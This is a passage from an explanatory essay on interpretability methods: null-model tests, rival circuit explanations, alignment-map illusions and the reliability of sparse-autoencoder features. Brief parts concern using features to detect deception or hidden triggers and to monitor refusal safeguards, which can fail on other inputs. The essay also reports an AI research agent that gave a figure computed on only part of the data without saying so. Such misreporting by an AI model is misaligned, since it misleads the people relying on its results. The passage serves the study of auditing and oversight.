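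The comparison holds for most of the work described here, though empirical and mathematical work overlap. Wu and colleagues used proofs to test an empirical account, and *Zoom In* had already noted that claims about a circuit's behaviour become questions of mathematics if the circuit is small enough. The results also depend on the people who produce them, even in a natural science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that every explanation depends on assumptions. For example, a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active at once and that the network combines them by simple addition. If either assumption is wrong, her later experiments may test claims about features that the network doesn't use.

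The right level of detail also depends on the purpose. A rough account of a feature may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing that the model never does a certain thing requires a far more precise one. In the scrubbing example, 0.9 might be enough for steering but not for a guarantee, because the missing tenth could contain the behaviour the guarantee is meant to rule out.

Precise claims take a lot of work and cover little. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the ten curve detectors and spent months on them. They point out that they understood the basics at first glance and that most neuron families would take far less effort. But the glance gave them only an initial claim, and they spent most of those months testing how well it held. Nanda and colleagues explained nearly everything a network did, but that network could only do addition.

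Even a complete account of a language model would not cover everything relevant to a safety decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this kind of research explains models, but people use systems in which a model may search the web, run programs or exchange messages with other models. An account of how a model chooses its next word may not explain what such a system does over several hours, especially if the decisive information is in a file the model wrote earlier and has just read back.

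## Checking that a finding is not an artefact of the method

Experiments can support a claim about a network because the claim is true, or because the method would have given the same result whatever the network was doing. In a well-known example from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to match by chance.

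*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests interpretability methods on BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones, so the network has learned nothing. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether combinations of its activations correlated with how positive the reviews were. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a label from a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

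Chance can explain the correlations. Anyone who tests 200 of them can expect about ten to pass at the 5% level by chance, and a standard correction would remove them. The probe is harder to dismiss because its accuracy is not due to chance. But even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations, so a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the pattern for "terrible" usually goes with a bad review. The probe's accuracy shows that someone can read sentiment from the activations, but not that the network computes sentiment or uses it.

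### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which a finding can go wrong.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample of inputs or the number of uncorrected tests | The correlations in the random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly | Labelling single neurons when the features are spread over many |
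| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Doctor" and "male" on the training sentences |
| Measuring something other than what is claimed | A correct measurement supports a different claim | Probe accuracy as evidence that the network uses sentiment |

More data reduces estimation error but does little about the other three problems. A researcher can detect misspecification by reporting how poorly even the best explanation fits, which a ranking of explanations would hide. Testing on comparison networks reveals many cases where a score doesn't measure what the researcher claims. Resolving non-identifiability usually requires new experiments.

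### The null test

A null model is a comparison network that lacks the mechanism in question. Adebayo and colleagues used random networks in this way to check heatmaps, and the same idea works as a statistical test for any finding with a score:

1. Compute the score for the trained network, for example the accuracy of a probe.
2. Build B null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights B times.
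3. Run the whole method again on each null model, including any training or searching, and compute the same score.
4. Count the null models that match or beat the trained network.
5. Calculate

p = (number that match or beat it + 1) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 99 random networks match or beat the trained network's score, p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. Adding 1 to both counts includes the trained network in the group. If it were no different from the random networks, it would be equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and would rank in the top five 5% of the time. If no random network matches its score, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 comparisons. With 20 random networks, the lowest is 1/21, or about 0.048.

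It is easy to do too little in step 3. A method that searches through thousands of circuits may find a good one by luck, so a fair comparison has to run the same search on every random network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to the trained BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed the test.

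This doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Its later layers did increasingly well compared with the random networks, and a probe can score well on film reviews just by recognising words. A more informative task would use labels that a probe could not predict from individual words, so that any success had to come from the network's processing.

A low p-value shows only that random networks of the same design rarely score as high. The researcher could still have misdescribed what training produced.

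### What different null models test

Random weights are only one choice. The others below answer different questions.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Would an untrained network of this design give the same result? |
| Word embeddings kept, later layers random | Do the later layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what this block has learned? |
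| Activations randomly rotated | Does the result depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Labels shuffled | Could the method fit any set of labels this well? |
| Partly trained network | Does the result appear before the network can do the task? |

In an experiment on Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings, which are the numbers the model assigns to each word before its layers start to process them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates on their own. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly ahead of the null models, so training had added some geographical structure. But someone who compared the probes only with guessing would have attributed to the layers information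 that was already mostly in the embeddings.

A null model that suits one method can also be useless for another. Rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn to undo the rotation. But the same rotation is a demanding comparison for labels on single neurons, as Bau and colleagues' experiment showed.

Most of these comparisons need little computation because they don't require retraining the network. Some need at most one run of the network on the test inputs.

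### Labels that hold in only one dataset

Researchers can't catch every illusion by comparing a trained network with a random one, because the trained network contains real structure that they may misread. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a neuron in BERT whose most activating sentences seemed to share a clear meaning. The apparent meaning changed when the researchers took the sentences from a different dataset.

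Suppose a neuron responds to both legal language and sports results. The ten sentences that activate it most are all about contracts in a collection of court judgments, but all about scores in a sports newspaper. A researcher who has only the judgments will confidently label the neuron "contracts", and more judgments will only confirm the label.

The pattern in the top-activating sentences is real, so a test against random networks might well support it. The researcher still needs to check the pattern on other datasets and on sentences from the whole range of activations. In their list of common pitfalls, Lan and colleagues recommend similar checks, using held-out data of a different kind and random samples in place of chosen examples.

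### Counting the explanations that fit

In the doctor example, two labels fit the training sentences because those sentences were badly chosen. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations remain when researchers can test every possible input. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as

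(A or B) and not (A and B)

or as

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

These give the same answers by different steps, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual ways of working out how a network computes XOR. In the circuit-first approach, they listed every part of the network that by itself computes XOR perfectly, then looked for logical steps that matched its neurons' activations. In the algorithm-first approach, they wrote down an algorithm and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs.

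To do a swap with the first formula, a researcher runs the network on the inputs (0, 0), where "A or B" is 0, and (1, 0), where it is 1. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly represent "A or B" from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, "A or B" is now 1 and "A and B" is still 0, so the network should output 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

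One of their XOR networks had only nine neurons, counting inputs and output, but it contained 85 perfect circuits. These had an average of about 536 logical interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The algorithm-first search tried just two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted with perfect accuracy, with at least one place for each.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the two hidden layers went from two neurons each to five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In this part of the study, Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the true totals are higher.

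Some of these explanations differ only technically. Eighty-five circuits in nine neurons must overlap heavily, and two that differ by one unimportant connection give much the same explanation. The two algorithms are a more serious problem, because they give different accounts of the steps the network takes.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

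### Experiments that separate the explanations

Choosing the smallest circuit may not identify a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are equally small, and because A and B are interchangeable, a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to pick one over the other.

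An intervention can. Set X to 0 and force one neuron to 1:

| | Output in normal use | Output with X = 0 and A forced to 1 | Output with X = 0 and B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network every time. Adding experiments cannot increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and here two more experiments left only one. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations, and a backup route may work only on some inputs.

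### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Swapping activations between inputs is also weaker when the information is spread over many neurons. Researchers then use an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains the map to make the swaps agree with the algorithm. The map is usually linear, often a rotation.

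Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network that solves a task will match any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
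- the network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers.

If the activations identify each input exactly, then the swapped coordinates identify a particular combination of inputs. A complicated enough map can convert each combination into activations that make the network produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The agreement between the network and the algorithm then comes from the map and is not evidence of how the network normally computes.

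The experiments went further than the proof because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the task with Mary and John on Pythia language models and tested an algorithm whose single intermediate step records the order of the names. With a complicated map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. A null test would have revealed this problem, because if all 99 random networks match a trained network's perfect score, p = (99 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 1.

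Testing the map on sentences with names absent from its training sentences also exposed the problem, because accuracy was low. Linear maps gave more sensible results from the start, and came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues take this as an intuitive reason to prefer linear maps, but they say they can't justify the preference formally. There is also evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways.

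*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation of the network, because a good explanation should help people predict new cases. Suppose a child decides whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and then whether those two answers agree. If she really uses these steps and can tell up from down, she should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which linear maps helped predict how well a language model would do on variants of a task. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary map fitted to one set of inputs to help with such predictions.

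### Patching a route the network doesn't use

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction may activate a "dormant" pathway that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

A network with three neurons, D, S and T, illustrates how this can happen. Its output is 2S + T. D carries the input but has no effect on the output. S can affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. T also carries the input, and in normal use it alone determines the output.

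| Run | D | S | T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second input | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| First input, with the D-and-S direction patched from the second | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The patched direction is an equal mixture of D and S. The sum D + S is 1 for the first input and 3 for the second, so the patch has to add 2, which it does by adding 1 to each neuron. The output changes from 1 to 3, the same output the second input would produce. An experimenter would naturally conclude that the network uses this direction to carry the input, although all the normal computation goes through T.

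Patching the two neurons separately reveals the mistake. Patching D has no effect because nothing later in the network uses it, and patching S has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. In a real network, an experimenter can split a direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, then patch only the part they use.

In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that it isn't inherently wrong for an intervention to use directions that later layers ignore, because the explanation still predicts the intervention's effect and gives the experimenter control over the output. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states its goal. That seems right for steering, where the goal is control. But the explanation doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer without an intervention, because S was 0 at the time.

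*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related illusion that needs no dormant pathway. A language model could have an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but connects to nothing. The model would also have a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" in the new coordinates changes "is" to "are". By this test, the model makes verbs plural for women, even though it writes correct English.

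They report that distributed alignment search finds such features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and on two-digit addition. The direction that changes the output is active in normal use, so a search for dormant pathways would miss it. A sensible precaution is to run the same search for a claim known to be false, such as the one about women and plural verbs. If the false claim also scores 95%, that score is weak evidence for the researcher's preferred claim.

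### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) provides the closest thing to a null test for circuits. Its strictest tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether all its connections are needed.

Lan and colleagues write the last requirement as a condition on each component k of a circuit C in a model M:

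F(M, C without k) > F(M, C)

where F measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's. Suppose the gap is 0.10 for the whole circuit, and removing each of three components in turn raises it to 0.30, raises it to 0.22 and leaves it at 0.10. The last component fails and the researcher should drop it.

Some of that change could be noise, so a statistical test is better than comparing two numbers. The condition also gives wrong results when a circuit contains duplicate routes, so Wang and colleagues removed other components first.

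### Re-running the research

All of these checks assume that the original experiment was done as described. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to verify this. It reads the report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings extend to new data or another model. They gave it 30 pieces of interpretability research, 10 by people and 20 by AI agents.

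More than 90% of the sample had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. These figures overstate the problem, because many of the failures were missing packages or incompatible software, and an item counted as failed if the evaluating agent failed it in any of three runs. The rates are also weak evidence about the published literature, since AI agents wrote two-thirds of the sample.

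Some of the problems were substantial. In a study of how a model predicts acronyms, the research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but the re-run gave a better one, 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure on only some of the examples, which a reader of the report could not have known.

The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and reported 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with the reviewers was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when it could not run the code or could read only the report. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with one reviewer per piece of research, so an independent panel might judge the 51 extra problems differently.

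Re-running code checks that a result is repeatable, but an artefact can be repeatable too. Repeating the analysis of the random BERT on the same weights and sentences would produce the same significant correlations. The agent's tests on new data and models come closer to checking whether the finding is true.

Lan and colleagues want the field to share this work through a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism that don't fit into papers. Practices that prove useful there, such as running every method on null models, would become guidelines. They also want a system that records which claims depend on which others, so that if a feature turned out to be an artefact, an auditor could find every circuit built on it. They warn that a study could pass a checklist and still be poor, and they present the guidelines as one part of an assessment.

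### Whether a network needs one true explanation

Non-identifiability is a serious problem for anyone who thinks each network runs one algorithm and that research should recover it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't rule out such an algorithm, but points out that nobody can claim to have found it until the evidence excludes the alternatives. The empirical-science account requires only falsifiable claims that have survived tests, and these need not be complete explanations. For example, "Either A or B is enough to produce this output" can be falsifiable and true even if the researcher cannot say more.

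Sciences often accept rival descriptions of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. Rival descriptions of a network are similarly harmless only if they predict the same results for everything someone might do with it. The circuits with A only and B only give the same results in normal use, but they predict different results if an engineer deletes A to remove a dangerous behaviour. An engineer who believed in the first circuit would expect the behaviour to stop, but B would keep producing it. She therefore needs to eliminate only the rivals that predict a different result for the change she plans to make.

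The theorem about unrestricted maps is a more serious threat to the account, because passing a test is no evidence for a claim if the researcher could have found a map that made any claim pass. Researchers can make it possible for a claim to fail by fixing the permitted maps in advance, keeping back some inputs for testing, and running the same search on random networks and for false claims. The conclusion will still depend on whether the network stores information in a form the permitted maps can reach. If it doesn't, a search for a dangerous mechanism may find nothing only because the maps were too simple.

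## Sparse autoencoders judged by all three accounts

Like a search with linear maps, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on how the network stores concepts. It can find them only if they are stored as directions, with only a few active at once. Researchers have scored SAEs with metrics, asked people to rate the features, tested claims about particular features by experiment, and tried SAEs on practical tasks. Of the methods for language models, SAEs offer the best chance to compare the three accounts on the same object.

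### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each concept needed its own neuron, a layer with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than that by using directions that are not quite at right angles to each other. This would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, since each neuron would contribute to many directions.

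An SAE tries to separate the concepts again. Its encoder turns the layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, h, most of which are zero. Its decoder uses h to rebuild the activations as closely as it can:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the SAE learns the weights W and b. Each number in h is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

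loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature activations and multiplies the total by λ, which sets how strongly training discourages the SAE from using many features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, four possible settings of the features compare as follows.

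| Feature activations | Rebuilt activations | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Using the third feature alone gives the same perfect reconstruction as using the first two together, but with a lower loss, so training favours it. Because of the penalty, the loss is slightly lower still when the feature's activation is a little too small. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

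An SAE is trained without a predefined set of concepts, so its features come without names. A language model usually labels them, as in the earlier work on neurons.

### Reconstruction scores and practical measures

Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error, by the average number of features active at once (called L0), and by a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

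H_orig is the language model's normal loss when it predicts the next word. H* is its loss when the SAE's rebuilt activations replace the real ones, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the SAE recovers (3.2 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.96 of the loss. Like the circuit scores, this score depends on the reference value. If the experimenter used average activations instead of zeros and the model's loss was 5.0, the same SAE would score 0.90.

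An SAE can do well on all three measures without explaining anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one feature active at a time. It could do this by having a separate feature for every set of activations it received, like a dictionary with an entry for every possible sentence.

Real SAEs are smaller, but the pressure to use few features can still distort them through what researchers call feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the SAE can reduce its penalty by adding the first-letter information to the "snake" direction and leaving the general feature off. The general feature might then be active on 95% of words that start with S and inactive on the rest for no apparent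 reason.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, one of which was absorption. Another, spurious correlation removal, resembles the problem with the doctor neuron. They train a classifier on data in which profession and gender go together, so it learns to use both. They then set a small number of gender-related SAE features (typically 20) to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising profession. It should improve if the SAE represents gender in a few dedicated features.

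The Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of generality at once, did best overall. At the usual values of L0, it came first on five of the eight measures, including absorption and spurious correlation removal. Several other designs reconstructed activations slightly better, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction would have ruled it out. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and the scores for automatic labels, but it made absorption worse in every design and, in most designs, made it harder to remove a spurious correlation.

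These results come mainly from one layer of one model, Gemma-2-2B. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAE lost its advantage at removing correlations, perhaps because a model that size represents professions and gender less clearly. The measures that need known concepts also test only a small fraction of an SAE's features. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight measures into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Even a supporter of the metric-based account therefore has to specify what an SAE is for before deciding which one is best.

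### What people make of the features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether SAE features make more sense to people than neurons do. A rater scored features and neurons from a small language model without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher. The blinding prevented the rater from favouring the features, but the rater was still judging plausibility, meaning whether a set of examples seemed to have something in common.

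SAE users also tend to rely on the automatic labels, which can be wrong even when the feature has a clear meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian items in a dataset almost perfectly. Its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

There is much less evidence on whether SAE features help people do anything. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) ran a small trial in which Danish students rated texts that a model had written while the experimenters changed its activations. Some of the students' scores were higher than those of the language model that normally rates the texts, but there was no clear sign that the rating model was biased. The trial was meant to check the rating model, and the students did not have to predict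 the behaviour of the network that wrote the texts or find a fault in it.

The AuditBench study comes closest to testing usefulness. In it, an AI agent had relevant SAE features but failed to follow them up. A person might have done better, but we cannot conclude that from a high clarity rating.

### Clear features in a random network

On the empirical-science account, a feature's label is a claim about the network, so labels from a trained network should do better than labels from a null model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights.

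Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model label them. The language model then read texts with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they replaced the numbers representing each word with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

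The control suggests the same explanation as for the probes on the random BERT. Each word keeps its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" and a language model can label it correctly, even though the feature comes from the text and not from anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many words each feature responded to. They measured it by the entropy

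−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each word. (The choice of base 2 here gives an answer in bits.) A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In the random models, features tended to stay tied to one word or a few. However, entropy was also high in the control with random noise, so a high value is not proof of abstraction.

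The label scores of trained and random models did not always overlap. The gap was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores of a similar kind distinguished trained from random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score cannot show that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

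### Features that depend on the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs discovered the one set of features that a network uses, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their seeds.

They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, and if its similarity to that partner was at least 0.7 in both cases.

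For SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. SAEs with the penalty in the worked example overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had reported overlaps above 90%.

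Many of the unmatched features had good labels, so they were not just noise, and any one SAE probably misses features that another would find. This undermines some researchers' original hope of using SAEs to list every feature in a model and then using the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie. An SAE may lack a feature for lying because of the random seed used to train it.

A newer result suggests the instability is less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, though, they tended to lie in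 the same regions of activation space across seeds.

A small example shows how two SAEs can share a region without sharing any features. Suppose the first has three features with directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and the second has three with directions

(2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3.

Both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, and the second is a rotation of the first. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so Paulo and Belrose's test would find no shared features. A claim about the whole region could therefore hold for both SAEs even when a claim about one of its features did not hold for both.

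This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what the network mostly does, but less so for someone looking for a hidden trigger. Such a trigger might be a rare, superficial pattern with almost no effect on ordinary text, so its feature could easily look unimportant by Gerasimov and colleagues' measures.

### Features that depend on the data

Whether a feature is reliable can also depend on the texts used to find it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kissane and colleagues used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusal, when a model declines a request. The feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. An engineer who monitored it to check a model's safeguards could be misled by input in a different format.

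Kantamneni and colleagues traced a similar failure to its cause. They used a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" to detect whether English sentences contained the phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then tested the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was more active on the English version than on any translation, and it did not activate at all on the French one.

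The original label was therefore too broad. The feature responds mainly to an English phrase rather than to the general idea of a living room. As with "doctor" and "male", only new sentences could distinguish between the two descriptions.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If an SAE has found the concepts that a network uses, its features should be useful for other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing probes that used SAE features with five kinds of ordinary probe on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They concentrated on hard conditions, where there were few examples, one label was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. They expected SAE features to help most in these conditions, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn something irrelevant.

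Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would favour whichever kind had more attempts. For most comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to pick a probe for each task, and tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved performance on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, this method picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. With few examples or a rare label, there was no meaningful gain. With wrong labels or a change in the data, they compared the two kinds of probe directly, and a standard ordinary probe did better on average.

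They also showed how a weak comparison can make SAEs look useful. When both kinds of probe read only the last word of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the tasks. When the SAE probes could use every word but the ordinary probes still read only the last, SAE probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every word.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, and afterwards gave the method lower priority. In the team's tests, ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAE features did.

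The features may still be right despite these failures. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the network's concepts might help a probe only slightly, because an ordinary probe can already learn a direction from labelled examples.

SAEs have also done poorly at steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For each concept, they tested how well different methods could detect it in a text and how well they could make the model write about it. A language model gave each steered text 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

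score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A text with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If a text gets 0 points on any criterion, its overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for producing fluent text that ignores the concept or for repeating the concept in gibberish.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
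| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the network's average activations on texts without the concept from its average activations on texts with the concept, and uses the result as a direction. It did better than SAE features at both tasks.

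The two SAE rows show that much of the trouble with detection came from choosing features by their labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features with labelled examples instead, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well without using the network's internals, so the detection task may be a poor test of what SAEs add. Better detection didn't lead to better steering.

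Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the low scores. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on this by labelling features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active on posts with that tag and inactive on other posts, and they kept the 50 best matches from each site. For several sites, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting.

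This comparison favors the SAEs in two ways. First, Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and had to steer towards each one, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the features that best matched a topic. Second, the LoRA score came from the original concepts. Prompting did better on the new topics than on the original ones, perhaps because the new topics were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too.

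Even so, the result is good evidence for the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also used a filter that favours features with a strong effect on the model's output, but removing it made only a modest difference. Features chosen only because they were active on posts about a topic usually made the model write about that topic. Predictions based on the labels could have failed when tested by intervention, but they usually held. For the empirical-science account, this matters more than whether a prompt would have steered the model better.

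### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Prompting, LoRA and ordinary probes all need somebody to specify the concept first. To train a probe for deception, for example, a researcher needs examples of deception. Defenders of SAEs therefore argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task, and that their real strength is finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

Kantamneni and colleagues found problems in two of their datasets through SAE features. The first dataset contained sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled grammatical, and most of those contained errors. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than an ordinary probe did.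 In the second dataset, a punctuation feature led them to notice that texts written by ChatGPT were more likely to end with a full stop than texts written by people, so a probe could tell the two apart without learning anything about style.

They later found that they could have discovered both problems by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe was most active. But they had noticed the problems through the SAE first, and knowing what to look for makes a second search easier. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction for the whole task, while an SAE can split the same information into several features that a person can inspect separately.

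In a safety search, an SAE is more useful when it finds something than when it finds nothing. A feature that seems to represent deception is a lead that researchers can test on new inputs and by intervening on the network. The absence of such a feature is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception, because an SAE trained with another seed or on other texts might have produced one. Measuring how good the leads are on average would require a study in which auditors search for unknown faults with and without an SAE, and the agents in AuditBench are only a first step towards that.

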